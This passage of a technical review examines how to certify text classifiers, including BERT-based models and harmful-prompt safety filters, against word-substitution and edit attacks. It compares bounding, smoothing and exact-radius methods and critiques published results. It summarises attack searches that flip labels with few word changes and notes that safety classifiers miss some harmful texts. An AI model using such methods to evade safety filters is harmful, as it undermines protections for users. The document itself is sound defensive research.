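They choose $\alpha$ in two ways. The quick way sets each $\alpha$ to 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller gap between the ReLU and its lower line. The slow way adjusts every $\alpha$ in the network step by step, much as in training, to raise the lower bound on the margin. As soon as that bound is above zero, the text is certified. Stopping early can't produce a false certificate, because the bounds are valid at every step.

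The team tested ten classifiers for film reviews and Yelp reviews. Eight were small transformers with one, two, three or six layers, and two were versions of TinyBERT, a four-layer model based on BERT. In each of 140 tasks per classifier, the program looked for the largest distance that the vector of a single word could move without changing the label. With one layer, the new methods certified about the same distance as Shi's. With six layers, the quick rule certified up to 1.8 times the distance and the slow search up to 3.6 times. For TinyBERT the gain reached about 2.7 times. The average times on film reviews were:

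| Classifier | Shi's bounds | Quick rule | Slow search |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| Six layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

These are the best-case gains, and typical ones can be much smaller. In a separate test on a three-layer model at a fixed distance, the slow search improved the lower bound on the margin by 0.46% on average. A tighter bound for softmax, the function that turns the products into weights, improved it by 1.18%, and the two together improved it by 1.61%.

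A more basic problem for word substitutions is that each certificate covers only one word, whose vector moves within a small ball while the other words stay fixed. Liu's team acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words. When only one word changes, exhaustive checking is exact and takes little compute. Yang's program took an average of 3.1 seconds to certify an IMDB review for full-sized BERT at budget 1, covering every synonym on the list at every position. Linear bounds would be worth computing at larger budgets, where there are too many texts to check, but the experiments included no tasks in which several words change at once.

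### Training with growth bounds

Another approach limits how fast the network's output can change. Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, define a growth bound matrix *M*. Its entry $M_{ij}$ is at least as large as the slope of output *i* with respect to input coordinate *j*, wherever one measures the slope. If the attacker moves each coordinate by $\delta_j$, then

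$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j|$$

If only one coordinate changes, by 0.3, and its entry in *M* is 2, the output changes by at most 0.6. To make the network less sensitive, Bouri and Saoud add the sum of the entries of *M* to the training loss. On IMDB, this lowered the sum from 96.5 to 45.3 for a BiLSTM. Each training pass through the data took 25 seconds, compared with nearly five minutes using interval bounds.

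Bouri and colleagues extended the method in 2026 by also limiting the curvature, which is the rate at which the slopes themselves change. They collect these limits in a second table *T* and prove that

$$|F_i(x + \delta) - F_i(x)| \le \sum_j M_{ij}\,|\delta_j| + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j,k} T_{ijk}\,|\delta_j|\,|\delta_k|$$

This bound is valid, but it can't certify anything that the 2025 formula doesn't, because it adds a number that is never negative to the same first term. In the example, a curvature limit of 1 would raise the bound from 0.6 to 0.645. Curvature limits tighten the bound only if the first term uses the slopes at the original text instead of the worst slopes anywhere. The extra penalty could still make the network more robust in practice, but that would have to be tested experimentally.

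*F* also covers only part of the network. A BiLSTM reads a text word by word in both directions and applies the same unit, called a cell, at every step. In both papers, *F* is a single cell, and the 2026 paper computes its limits only for the last cell in each direction. For convolutional networks (CNNs), *F* covers the convolution and the pooling after it. Neither version of *F* includes the final layer, which produces the label scores. Certifying a text would require carrying the change from every replaced word through all the cells and the final layer, then comparing the result with the margin. For BERT, the 2025 paper uses the pre-trained model to supply word vectors to a smaller network and derives no growth bounds for BERT itself.

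Neither paper reports how many texts such a test would certify. The 2025 paper reports "84.3% certified robust accuracy" on IMDB, and the 2026 paper reports 90.7% on Yahoo! Answers, a dataset of questions sorted into ten topics. Both figures are accuracies under the particle swarm attack. They count texts for which this one search method found no adversarial example, so a better search could lower them.

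The two figures may not be comparable. The 2026 paper tests the attack only on texts that the classifier already labelled correctly. The 2025 paper mentions no such restriction, and its accuracies under attack are all lower than its accuracies on unaltered texts, as expected if it counted every text. The last column below gives the product of the two 2026 figures, as an estimate of accuracy under attack over all texts.

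| Dataset and model | 2025: unaltered | 2025: under attack | 2026: unaltered | 2026: under attack, correct texts only | 2026: under attack, all texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 90.2% | 84.3% | 79.4% | 92.3% | 73.3% |
| IMDB, BiLSTM | 89.6% | 84.3% | 88.4% | 92.4% | 81.7% |
| Yahoo, CNN | 72.8% | 67.3% | 63.3% | 90.7% | 57.4% |
| Yahoo, BiLSTM | 73.0% | 68.6% | 66.4% | 89.8% | 59.6% |

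The 2026 paper reports a gain of 23.4 points (90.7 minus 67.3) for the CNN on Yahoo. If the 2025 figures cover all texts, the newer method is worse in all four rows, by about 10 points in the Yahoo CNN row.

Training with growth bounds seems to help against attacks. Under the particle swarm attack on IMDB, the same CNN kept 1.4% accuracy without any defence, 75.9% with Jia's interval training, and 84.3% with the 2025 growth bounds. But Bouri and Saoud provide evidence only that the trained model is less sensitive, which does not certify that no substitution changes the label.

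### A counterexample that is not a text

Kezins and colleagues, who drew boxes around the representations of harmful prompts, avoided having to bound a transformer by verifying only the final layer, which comes after it. Their three classifiers use BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 (8B) to turn a prompt into a single list of numbers. The final layer converts a weighted sum of these numbers into a score between 0 and 1, and the classifier blocks the prompt if the score is above a threshold.

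The boxes were built from 10,000 harmful texts. For a weighted sum, the interval formula gives the exact minimum over a box, without the usual errors from later layers. The calculation takes time proportional to the length of the list. Every arrangement of boxes tested contained a point that scored below the threshold.

The method is complete for boxes but not for prompts, because a bad point is a list of numbers at the end of the network and there may be no prompt that produces it, just as no word had the vector (0, 0) in the earlier example. The team could not turn bad points back into text, so if the method finds one, the answer for the prompts is "unknown".

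The team then found better evidence by a simpler method, which was to check how each classifier scored the harmful texts used to build the boxes. Every classifier gave some of these texts very low scores. The lowest score ranged from 0.002 to 0.070 across the classifiers, while the thresholds ranged from 0.13 to 0.80. These are real texts that the classifiers fail to block, and finding them required no verification. They also explain part of the result, since a single box around all the harmful texts has to include the ones that the classifier misses.

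Because no box passed, the team also fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful texts and calculated how much of each distribution lies above the threshold. This share was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. Lowering BERT's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but the proportion of blocked prompts that were harmful fell from 93% to 63% on a test set that was half harmless. These percentages for the distributions apply to prompts drawn from them at random, and an attacker has no reason to choose prompts that way.

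Even if a box passed, certifying the classifier against word substitutions would still mean proving that every allowed version of a prompt ends up inside the box, which requires bounds on the whole transformer.

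## Certificates for randomly smoothed classifiers

Bounding every number inside a large transformer is slow, and the bounds get looser with depth. Randomized smoothing avoids both problems by building a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier, that is easier to certify. The smoothed classifier makes many randomly altered copies of a text, runs the original classifier, called the base classifier, on each copy, and returns the most common label.

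Write $p_c(X)$ for the vote share of label *c*, meaning the probability that the base classifier *F* gives label *c* to a random copy of *X*. The smoothed classifier is

$$G(X) = \arg\max_c p_c(X)$$

A certificate for *G* does not apply to *F*, so a developer who certifies *G* but deploys *F* has no guarantee. In the toy review, suppose each copy replaces "superb", "gripping" and "moving" with random words from their substitution sets. All 27 versions are equally likely, and *F* labels 22 of them positive, so "positive" gets 81% of the vote. An attacker can flip *F* by changing "superb" to "fine" and "gripping" to "absorbing". But random copies of the altered review are drawn from the same 27 versions with the same probabilities, so the vote is still 81% and *G* still returns "positive". *F* has a radius of 1, while *G* has a radius of 3, the highest possible here.

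### The masking bound

*Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes RanMASK, which hides words instead of replacing them. Each copy of the text keeps *k* of its *n* words, chosen at random, and has a neutral placeholder in every other position. The team trains the base classifier on masked texts so that it can still label them.

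Suppose an attacker changes *d* words. We can limit the damage in three steps:

1. There are $\binom{n}{k}$ ways to choose the words to keep, and $\binom{n-d}{k}$ of them avoid every changed word.
2. If the kept words avoid every change, the masked copy of the altered text is identical to that of the original, so *F* gives both the same label.
3. Only the other copies can change their votes. At worst, all of them voted for the correct label before the attack and none do afterwards.

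The vote share of the correct label can therefore fall by at most

$$\Delta_d = 1 - \binom{n-d}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

If the share was at least $\underline{p}$ before the attack and $\underline{p} - \Delta_d$ is above 0.5, the label keeps its majority. For a text of 20 words with two kept, there are 190 possible copies. Starting from a share of 0.95:

| Words changed | Copies that avoid every change | Largest fall | Share left |
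|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 171 | 0.100 | 0.850 |
| 2 | 153 | 0.195 | 0.755 |
| 3 | 136 | 0.284 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 120 | 0.368 | 0.582 |
| 5 | 105 | 0.447 | 0.503 |
| 6 | 91 | 0.521 | 0.429 |

The certified radius is 5. Even a unanimous vote wouldn't raise it, because six changes could lower the vote share by 0.521, from 1 to less than half. Keeping one word instead of two would raise the maximum radius to 9, but *F* would have to label the text from a single word. If the copies kept ten words, each word would appear in half of them, and the method couldn't certify even one change.

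### Estimating the votes

A 200-word text with 20 words kept has about 10^27 possible masked copies, too many to check. RanMASK therefore samples 1,000 copies to choose the label and another 5,000 to estimate its vote share. The second sample has to be new because a label that won partly by luck would have an inflated share of the votes that chose it. From the second sample, RanMASK computes a lower bound on the label's vote share with 95% confidence. A label with 95.5% of 5,000 votes gets a bound of about 0.95, which gives a radius of 5 in the example. At 99.9% confidence, the bound drops to about 0.946 and the radius to 4.

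The certificate applies to the exact vote shares, but a deployed program only estimates them from a sample. After five worst-case changes, the correct label may have just 50.3% of the vote, and a sample of 1,000 copies would then favour the wrong label about 40% of the time. One remedy is to abstain when the vote is close. The certification procedure of Wang and colleagues abstains unless the lead is statistically significant. With two labels and 1,000 votes, the leading label needs at least 532. An attacker may still be able to force an abstention, so someone has to decide how to handle texts on which the classifier abstains.

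### Why the certified radius is only a lower bound

A certified radius of 5 means that the smoothed classifier's *R* is at least 5, or equal to *m* if the text has fewer than five replaceable words. The true *R* may be larger because the bound assumes that every copy containing a changed word switches its vote, although Zeng's team point out that a few of the attacker's words are often not enough to fool *F*. The bound also allows for sampling error and covers every possible replacement word, including many outside the evaluator's substitution sets.

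More sampling can remove only the part of the gap between the certified radius and the true radius that is due to sampling error. For a similar method called SAFER, Ye and colleagues prove that the vote shares alone cannot give a better bound, because some base classifier with the same shares would lose as much of the vote as the bound allows. *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also defines the true radius and the smoothing radius separately.

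An attack on *G* gives an upper bound on *R*, but majority voting can hide the scores that guide the attack's search. With 5% of words masked, RanMASK certifies almost nothing, yet its accuracy under TextFooler on AG News, a dataset of short news texts, was 68.6% when the copies voted. Accuracy was 13.2% when Zeng's team averaged the copies' scores instead. They recommend averaging when testing a defence, because the higher figure is largely due to TextFooler lacking the scores it needs to guide its search.

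### Listed synonyms or any word

SAFER makes its random copies by replacing words with related ones, as in the toy example. Each word has a sampling set, from which the program draws replacements, and a synonym set, which contains the words an attacker may use. If an attacker changes a word to a synonym with exactly the same sampling set, the vote shares don't change at all. Otherwise the possible change depends on the overlap, the fraction of the first word's sampling set that the synonym's set also contains. With $q_j$ as the smallest overlap for word *j*, and *r* as the number of words the attacker may change, no label's share can change by more than

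$$1 - q_1 q_2 \cdots q_r$$

where the product uses the *r* words with the least overlap. Two words with an overlap of 0.9 each allow a change of 0.19. Because the correct label can lose that much while a rival gains as much, SAFER requires a lead of more than 0.38.

Ye and colleagues build each word's sampling set from the words linked to it by a chain of synonyms, keeping the 100 nearest. If a chain links fewer than 100 words, all of them have the same sampling set, so swapping one for another doesn't weaken the certificate. This is why SAFER can often certify a text even when the attacker may change every word. On IMDB, its certified accuracy with a CNN was 81.2%, compared with 79.7% for Jia's interval method. With BERT, which interval methods couldn't handle at the time, it was 87.4%.

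Larger sampling sets make the vote more stable but preserve less of the original text. With at most 20 words per set, the smoothed CNN labelled 88.5% of the reviews correctly and had a certified accuracy of 65.6%. With up to 1,000 words, the figures were 67.5% and 65.1%, so the CNN labelled far fewer reviews correctly, but nearly all of its correct answers had a certificate.

A SAFER certificate does not hold if the attacker uses a word outside its synonym list. RanMASK's bound does not depend on the replacement words, so it also covers unlisted synonyms and misspellings, but only when the attacker changes a few positions.

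The guarantee also covers words that reverse the meaning. A masking certificate with radius 3 for the toy review would guarantee that *G* also calls "The acting was terrible, the plot dull, the ending flat" positive. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024; not the Huang who worked on interval bounds) note that sentiment can depend on a single adjective, while fake-news detection usually relies on features of the whole text. A large masking radius is therefore more desirable for a fake-news detector than for a classifier of short reviews.

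### Why RanMASK's published radii are too high

Zeng and colleagues report certifying more than half of AG News texts against any change of five words, and more than half of the film-review sentences in the SST2 dataset against any change of two. These figures have two problems.

They multiply the largest fall by a factor β, the share of correct votes among the copies that contain a changed word. This is valid if β is calculated for the words the attacker changes. But they averaged β over random positions, found that it was close to the overall vote share, and used that share instead. An attacker can choose the most informative words, for which β may be close to 1. In the 20-word example, a vote share of 0.91 certifies four changes without β, and five with the vote share as β, since 0.91 − 0.91 × 0.447 = 0.503. Yet if every copy containing any of the five changed words had voted correctly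 before the attack and wrongly after it, the share would drop to 0.463.

The other problem is an off-by-one error. The printed procedure increases *d* until the test fails, then returns that value. The results fit this reading. With 40% of the words masked, a changed word appears in about 60% of the copies, so even with the shortcut the remaining share is at most about 0.4. No text can then pass the test for one change, yet the table gives a median radius of 1. The headline figures of five and two words should therefore probably be four and one, even before correcting β.

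### Inserted and deleted words

Inserting a single word also voids a certificate that covers only substitutions. CERT-ED instead certifies edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another. Each random copy deletes every word with probability $p_{\text{del}}$. If a copy deletes everything the attacker added or changed, it could equally have come from the original text. With two labels, the certified radius is

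$$r = \left\lfloor \log_{p_{\text{del}}} (1.5 - \underline{p}) \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. A vote share of 0.95 and a deletion rate of 90% give a radius of 5, the same as in the masking example but for a wider range of attacks. Deletion is also slightly better for replacements alone. *RS-Del* (2023), which introduced the deletion method, proves that its bound is tighter than the masking bound at the same rate and vote share.

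A fixed deletion rate of 90% can't certify more than six edits, however long the text is, because $0.9^7$ is less than half. *AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by much of the same team, lets the rate rise with length. For IMDB, it keeps an average of 23 words from any review of at least average length, so it deletes 90% of a 231-word review and 95% of a 460-word one. An inserted word changes the deletion rate as well as the text, so the proof has to compare copies made at two different rates. A variant, AdaptDel+, uses training data to choose how many words to keep for each range of lengths.

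The table gives accuracy on unaltered texts, with the mean certified radius in brackets. Misclassified texts count as radius 0 in this mean. The base model is RoBERTa, a relative of BERT.

| Texts | No smoothing | RanMASK | CERT-ED | AdaptDel | AdaptDel+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviews, five labels | 69.3% | 57.2% (0.61) | 58.6% (0.75) | 57.0% (0.99) | 56.2% (0.77) |
| IMDB reviews | 93.5% | 86.9% (2.33) | 88.3% (2.35) | 88.0% (2.86) | 88.1% (2.77) |
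| Spam emails | 98.0% | 97.7% (5.09) | 97.8% (5.03) | 97.7% (6.25) | 96.9% (12.35) |
| Unreliable news | 99.2% | 97.9% (4.83) | 98.2% (4.94) | 97.9% (5.65) | 95.1% (10.69) |

RanMASK's radii count only replacements, so a radius in its column is a weaker guarantee than the same radius in the other columns. The largest gains are for spam and unreliable news, where a few remaining words are usually enough to identify the class. For IMDB reviews, even the best method certifies an average of fewer than three edits in about 231 words.

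### Language models and safety filters

Smoothing needs only the base classifier's predictions, so it can work with a language model behind an API. CluCERT (Wang et al., December 2025) applies it to GPT-3.5. A language model first shortens the text to its most informative words. CluCERT then hides some of those words, fills the gaps with synonyms, groups the resulting texts by meaning, and counts votes only from the largest group. The average radius was 1.58 words on SST-2, 3.51 on AG News and 1.16 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With the same shortening step, RanMASK averaged 1.24, 2.78 and 0.80.

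These figures are better read as estimates than as certificates. The masking bound applies only if the original and the altered text give the same copy once every changed word is hidden. CluCERT fills each gap with a synonym of the hidden word, so if an attacker changes "superb" to "fine", the gap may get a synonym of "fine" instead of one of "superb". The two copies can then differ, and the proof no longer holds. The radius also counts changes to the shortened text, and one change to the full text could alter several words there by affecting which words are kept.

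Delattre and colleagues certify safety filters that classify a text and an image together, with text-only smoothing as a special case. They show that separate certificates for the text and the image are not enough, because an attacker can stay within both limits and still change the joint decision.

The filter can also block an input whenever the share of "unsafe" votes exceeds a threshold much lower than a majority. In the 20-word masking example, lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise the certified radius from 5 to 11, because 11 changes can lower the share from 0.95 only to 0.139. The guarantee covers only "unsafe" verdicts, and the filter would block a harmless prompt whenever more than a tenth of its copies were classified as unsafe.

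### What smoothing costs

AdaptDel's tests used 1,000 model calls to label each text and another 4,000 to certify it. On one A100 GPU, certifying an IMDB review took an average of 13.3 seconds with RanMASK, 3.3 with CERT-ED, 2.9 with AdaptDel and 1.8 with AdaptDel+. The last three are faster because deletion shortens the copies, while RanMASK leaves a placeholder for every hidden word. Calls to a commercial model also cost money. Wang's team generated 1,000 altered copies of each of 2,000 texts, or two million per dataset.

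The loss of accuracy depends on how many words are needed to determine the label. When Zeng's team raised the masking rate on AG News from 40% to 90%, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.1%. On SST2, accuracy fell from 92.4% at the mildest settings to 81.4% at 80% masking, and to 49.6%, no better than guessing, at 90%. Heavy masking can remove every word that indicates the label. In the toy review, if each copy keeps one of the ten words, 70% of the copies contain none of the three words of praise.

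## Bounding and computing the robustness radius

A smoothing certificate bounds the radius from below, and only for the smoothed classifier. To find *R* for an ordinary classifier, an evaluator can work from both sides, using a verifier to raise a lower bound *L* and an attack to reduce an upper bound *U*:

1. Start with *L* = 0, because the classifier labels the original text correctly, and *U* = *m*, the number of replaceable words.
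2. Run an attack. If it succeeds, put the original words back one at a time wherever the label stays wrong. When no more words can go back, count the replacements that remain and set *U* to one less than that number, unless *U* is already lower.
3. Try to certify budget *L* + 1. If this works, raise *L* by one. If the verifier finds an adversarial example instead, set *U* to *L*, because every smaller budget is already known to be safe.
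4. Repeat until *L* = *U* or time runs out.

*R* lies between *L* and *U* at every stage, so an evaluator who has to stop early can still report both numbers. On the toy review, the procedure goes as follows:

| Step | Result | Possible values of *R* |
|---|---|---|
| Start | The original scores +1.0 | 0 to 3 |
| Greedy attack without a budget | "Fine, absorbing, touching" scores −0.6 | 0 to 2 |
| Restore "moving" | The score is still negative, at −0.2 | 0 to 1 |
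| Try to restore "superb" or "gripping" | Either one makes the score positive | 0 to 1 |
| Check the six texts with one replacement | All are positive | 1 |

If the attack had found only "excellent, absorbing, touching", *U* would have stayed at 2, and the evaluator would have had to check texts with two replacements until one of them flipped the label. A good attack therefore saves verification work at the largest budget, which takes the most computation.

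Checking larger budgets takes much more computation, which is also why it is better to raise the budget one step at a time. Binary search needs fewer checks, but some of them take far too much computation. For a text with 20 replaceable words and five substitutes each, it would start at budget 10, which allows more than a trillion texts. Budgets 1 and 2 together allow fewer than 5,000.

With an incomplete verifier, the bounds may never meet, and the evaluator then needs a tighter verifier or a better attack to narrow the gap.

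Both bounds must refer to the same classifier and the same substitution sets. If *L* exceeds *U*, either the classifiers or substitution sets differ, or one of the programs has a bug.

The upper bound depends heavily on the attack. Yang and colleagues ran three attacks on 1,000 IMDB reviews that BERT had labelled correctly, and counted how often each attack found an adversarial example with fewer replacements than the other two. Their beam method did so for 498 reviews, and TextFooler and the particle swarm did so for none. The beam method replaced 4.52 words on average when it succeeded, so BERT's radius on the reviews where it succeeded averages at most about 3.5.

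### TextVerifier

Sun and Ruan automated the two-sided search in TextVerifier. The program needs only the classifier's scores, so it works on a full-sized BERT without any analysis of the network's layers. In round *p* it does the following:

1. Run the classifier on every text with *p* replaced words, many at a time on a graphics processor. If any text gets a wrong label, set both bounds to *p* and stop.
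2. Otherwise, set the lower bound to *p* and rank the combinations of *p* words by how much replacing them lowers the score of the correct label.
3. Apply the highest-ranked replacements on top of one another until the label flips.
4. Put each changed word back on its own to see how much it contributes, then restore the least useful words together, as many as possible without correcting the label. The number of words still changed is the upper bound.
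5. Go on to round *p* + 1.

A user can interrupt the program and take the current bounds. The program also gives an estimate halfway between them, with half the gap as the margin of error.

Sun and Ruan report the bounds for a CNN on one Yelp review. After round 1 the bounds were 1 and 9, for an estimate of 5 ± 4. In round 3 they met at 3. The program had ruled out every single word and every pair, then found a combination of three words whose replacement changed the prediction. The minimal adversarial distance *d* is therefore 3, and the radius as defined in this report is 2.

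This numbering also makes the program do unnecessary work. In the toy review, round 1 finds no single replacement that flips the label and sets the lower bound to 1. Combining "fine" and "absorbing" then flips it, which sets the upper bound to 2. At that point *R* can only be 1, but TextVerifier treats the gap as unresolved and starts checking the texts with two replacements. An evaluator who doesn't want further adversarial examples can stop as soon as the upper bound is one more than the lower bound. When the bounds are 2 and 3, this saves checking every combination of three words.

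Sun and Ruan tested BERT on 1,000 sentences, of which it classified almost 900 correctly. The bounds had met for more than 850 of these by the end of round 2, which Sun and Ruan present as evidence that the program converges quickly. The bounds meet when the program finds a wrong label, so nearly all of these sentences must have a radius of 0 or 1, which is also evidence that BERT is fragile.

Yang's team, by contrast, certified BERT at budget 2 on 60% of short film reviews. The substitution sets probably explain much of the difference. Yang's team allowed at most five filtered substitutes per word, while TextVerifier allowed up to 50 on one dataset of film reviews and 20 on the others. Some of TextVerifier's published adversarial examples contain clear mistakes. One changes "a grief that could lead a man across centuries" to "a grief that gotten lead a man across centuries", and another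 replaces "sideline" with "teammates".

TextVerifier's attack does find examples with few changes. The table gives the average number of words replaced in successful attacks on BERT, using TextVerifier's upper bounds from round 1:

| Texts | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | Particle swarm | TextVerifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews | 3.15 | 2.23 | 3.39 | 1.57 |
| IMDB reviews | 15.55 | 5.42 | 4.87 | 4.50 |
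| Yelp reviews | 9.59 | 6.10 | 6.67 | 4.12 |
| AG News | 8.82 | 6.48 | 9.22 | 3.67 |

These attacks draw their candidate words from different sources, so the table does not isolate the quality of the search.

Keeping the best adversarial example from all the rounds so far guarantees that the upper bound never rises from one round to the next. Sun and Ruan argue that the bound can never rise, because larger combinations give the attack more to choose from, but a greedy search can do worse with more choices.

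The main limitation is the number of texts to check. With 25 replaceable words and 20 synonyms each, round 1 covers 500 texts, round 2 covers 120,000 and round 3 covers 18.4 million. Sun and Ruan therefore limited the short film reviews to 100 words and all other texts to 50, although an average IMDB review has more than 200. TextVerifier can process longer texts, but the bounds will be further apart when time runs out.

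### An exact radius from an integer program

For some networks, a single optimization problem gives the exact robustness radius, without a separate attack and verifier. In *Robustness Evaluation of Text Classification Models Using Mathematical Optimization*, Tomonari, Nishino and Yamamoto (2022) turned the search for the fewest replacements into an integer linear program, a problem in which some variables must be whole numbers and every condition is a linear equation or inequality. They solved it with the commercial program Gurobi.

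Number the substitutes for word *i* from 1 to $s_i$, and let 0 stand for the original word. The binary variable $b_{ij}$ is 1 if word *j* from this list appears at position *i*, and 0 otherwise. With $v_{ij}$ as the vector of that word, the problem is

$$\text{minimize} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{s_i} b_{ij}$$

subject to

$$\sum_{j=0}^{s_i} b_{ij} = 1 \quad \text{for every position } i$$

$$v'_i = \sum_{j=0}^{s_i} b_{ij}\, v_{ij} \quad \text{for every position } i$$

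$$\arg\max_c F_c(v'_1, \dots, v'_n) \neq y$$

The sum to be minimized leaves out *j* = 0, so it counts only real replacements. The first condition requires exactly one word at each position, the second assigns that word's vector to the position, and the third requires a wrong label. The minimum is *d*, so *R* = *d* − 1. If no choice of words satisfies all the conditions, the text has no adversarial example at any budget.

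For the toy review, the wrong-label condition is a single inequality:

$$1.0 - 0.7\,b_{\text{fine}} - 0.2\,b_{\text{excellent}} - 0.5\,b_{\text{absorbing}} + 0.2\,b_{\text{riveting}} - 0.4\,b_{\text{touching}} - 0.1\,b_{\text{affecting}} \le 0$$

A solver can find the minimum here without trying all 27 texts. It first lets the variables take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. The smallest total that brings the score down to 0 is then 1.6 replacements, made up of all of "fine" and 60% of "absorbing". A real text needs at least as many, and the number must be whole, so at least two replacements are necessary. Replacing "fine" and "absorbing" flips the label, so two are also enough, and *d* = 2. When the lower and upper bounds don't match at first, the solver fixes some variables at 0 or 1 and repeats the calculation for each case, which brings the bounds closer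 together.

The toy classifier only adds up scores, but a neural network also has ReLUs, and Tomonari and colleagues give each one another binary variable, *a*. If its input *z* always lies between a negative number *l* and a positive number *u*, its output *h* must satisfy

$$h \ge z, \qquad h \ge 0, \qquad h \le u\,a, \qquad h \le z - l\,(1 - a)$$

When *a* = 1, the last condition becomes *h* ≤ *z*. Since *h* ≥ *z* as well, *h* = *z*. When *a* = 0, the third condition becomes *h* ≤ 0, so *h* = 0. The solver can't pick the wrong case. If *z* is −1, for example, *a* = 1 would require *h* to be at most −1 and at least 0, which is impossible.

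If the limits show that a unit's input is always positive or always negative, the unit needs no binary variable. When there are more than two labels, a similar encoding of the maximum function expresses the condition that the classifier chooses a wrong label.

The method works only for networks made of linear steps and functions with straight pieces, such as ReLU, which rules out the products in a transformer's self-attention. Tomonari's team used a very small network:

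| Layer | Numbers it outputs | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Word vectors, two numbers for each of 200 positions | 400 | 40,000 |
| Weighted sums | 64 | 25,664 |
| ReLU | 64 | 0 |
| Label scores | 2 | 130 |

That is about 66,000 parameters, while the BERT model in Yang's tests has 110 million. The solver took at most a few seconds per text.

The team trained three versions of the network, one normally and two with adversarial examples, which came either from TextFooler or from the integer program. They then tested all three on 1,000 IMDB reviews and 500 sentences from SST2. The attacker could replace any number of words. The replacements column gives the mean of *d*:

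| Training | IMDB: accuracy | IMDB: under attack | IMDB: replacements | SST2: accuracy | SST2: under attack | SST2: replacements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 81.9% | 0% | 4.81 | 83.8% | 28.0% | 1.99 |
| With TextFooler examples | 81.5% | 0% | 5.86 | 82.0% | 47.8% | 2.31 |
| With integer-program examples | 80.7% | 0% | 7.28 | 82.0% | 51.6% | 2.49 |

On IMDB, accuracy under attack is 0 for all three models because every review had an adversarial example in its perturbation space, so this measure doesn't distinguish them. The mean number of replacements does, because an attacker has to change about 50% more words to fool the last model than the first. Excluding reviews that the models already mislabelled, the mean radii are 3.81, 4.86 and 6.28.

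The SST2 averages are harder to interpret because *d* is undefined for a sentence without an adversarial example. For the last model, 63% of the sentences it labelled correctly have none. Its average of 2.49 covers only the other 37%, so it understates how much more robust this model is.

On this small network, TextFooler had exactly the same accuracy under attack as the integer program in all six tests, but it often replaced more words than necessary. It changed three words to flip "an occasionally funny but overall limp fish-out-of-water story" from negative to positive, while the integer program changed only "funny" to "hilarious". An attack can therefore be good enough to measure accuracy under attack and still give a poor estimate of the radius.

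Fewer replacements also produced better texts. Nine native speakers rated adversarial examples for the normally trained IMDB model on a scale from 1 to 4. Grammar averaged 2.18 with TextFooler and 2.51 with the integer program, while similarity in meaning averaged 2.16 and 2.37. Even the texts with the fewest possible changes were mediocre, which suggests that the synonym lists were too broad.

### Radii in embedding distance

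La Malfa and colleagues also compute upper and lower bounds on a maximal safe radius, but they measure it as a distance between word vectors. They choose one or more positions in the text, keep the other words fixed, and ask how far the vectors at those positions can move before the label changes.

The upper bound comes from Monte Carlo tree search, a method better known from programs that play board games. Each branch at the first level of the tree stands for changing one word, and each level below adds another. The program tries random replacements at a branch and records the largest drop in the classifier's confidence. To decide where to search next, it picks the branch *v* with the highest value of

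$$\frac{Q(v)}{N(v)} + \alpha \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N(v')}{N(v)}}$$

where *Q* is the recorded drop, *N* counts the visits to a branch, *v′* is the branch above *v*, and α is 0.5. The first term favours branches that have worked well, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. When a replacement flips the label, its distance from the original is an upper bound.

For the lower bound, the team adapted two existing tools, CNN-Cert for convolutional networks and POPQORN for LSTMs. Both use linear bounds to prove that the label stays the same everywhere within some distance. In one example, the proven region around "strange" contains "odd", so replacing "strange" with "odd" is safe. "Timeless" lies between the lower and upper bounds, so the bounds don't establish whether substituting it would change the label.

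The gap between the bounds is usually wide. The table shows averages for replacing a single word, with 50-dimensional GloVe embeddings. The distances are fractions of the embedding's diameter, which is the largest distance between any two words.

| Texts | Lower bound | Words with a harmful replacement | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB reviews | 0.018 | 5.1% | 0.951 |
| AG News | 0.005 | 10.8% | 0.898 |
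| Film-review sentences (SST) | 0.007 | 37.4% | 0.646 |
| Short news texts (NEWS) | 0.001 | 34.0% | 0.679 |

Words for which the search found no harmful replacement inflate the average upper bound, because the team assigned each of them the full diameter, 1. On SST, these are 62.6% of the words and contribute 0.626 to the average of 0.646. The other 37.4% contribute the remaining 0.020, so their upper bounds average about 0.05, which is still roughly seven times the average lower bound.

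The lower bound also depends strongly on the embedding. On SST, with embeddings trained alongside the classifier, the bound fell from 0.278 of the diameter with 5 dimensions to 0.002 with 100, while accuracy rose from 75.0% to 81.8%. For some IMDB reviews and small embeddings, the lower bound at a position was larger than the diameter, so no word in the vocabulary could change the label at that position, even one with an unrelated meaning.

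These figures cannot be compared with a number of words. They apply to positions chosen in advance, and all the figures in the table allow only one word to change. Even if every position in a text were safe against every possible word, that would prove only that *R* is at least 1, because two changes together might still flip the label. La Malfa's team add that, for embeddings such as GloVe, a single distance contains too little information to show how much a change matters.

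A safe distance in embedding space can be converted into a number of safe word replacements if the proof lets every position move at once. Suppose every listed substitute is within Euclidean distance *D* of its original word. Then *k* replacements move the whole text by at most $D\sqrt{k}$. If the label cannot change within distance ε, it cannot change under $(\varepsilon / D)^2$ or fewer replacements. For example, ε = 0.2 and *D* = 0.1 would certify four replacements.

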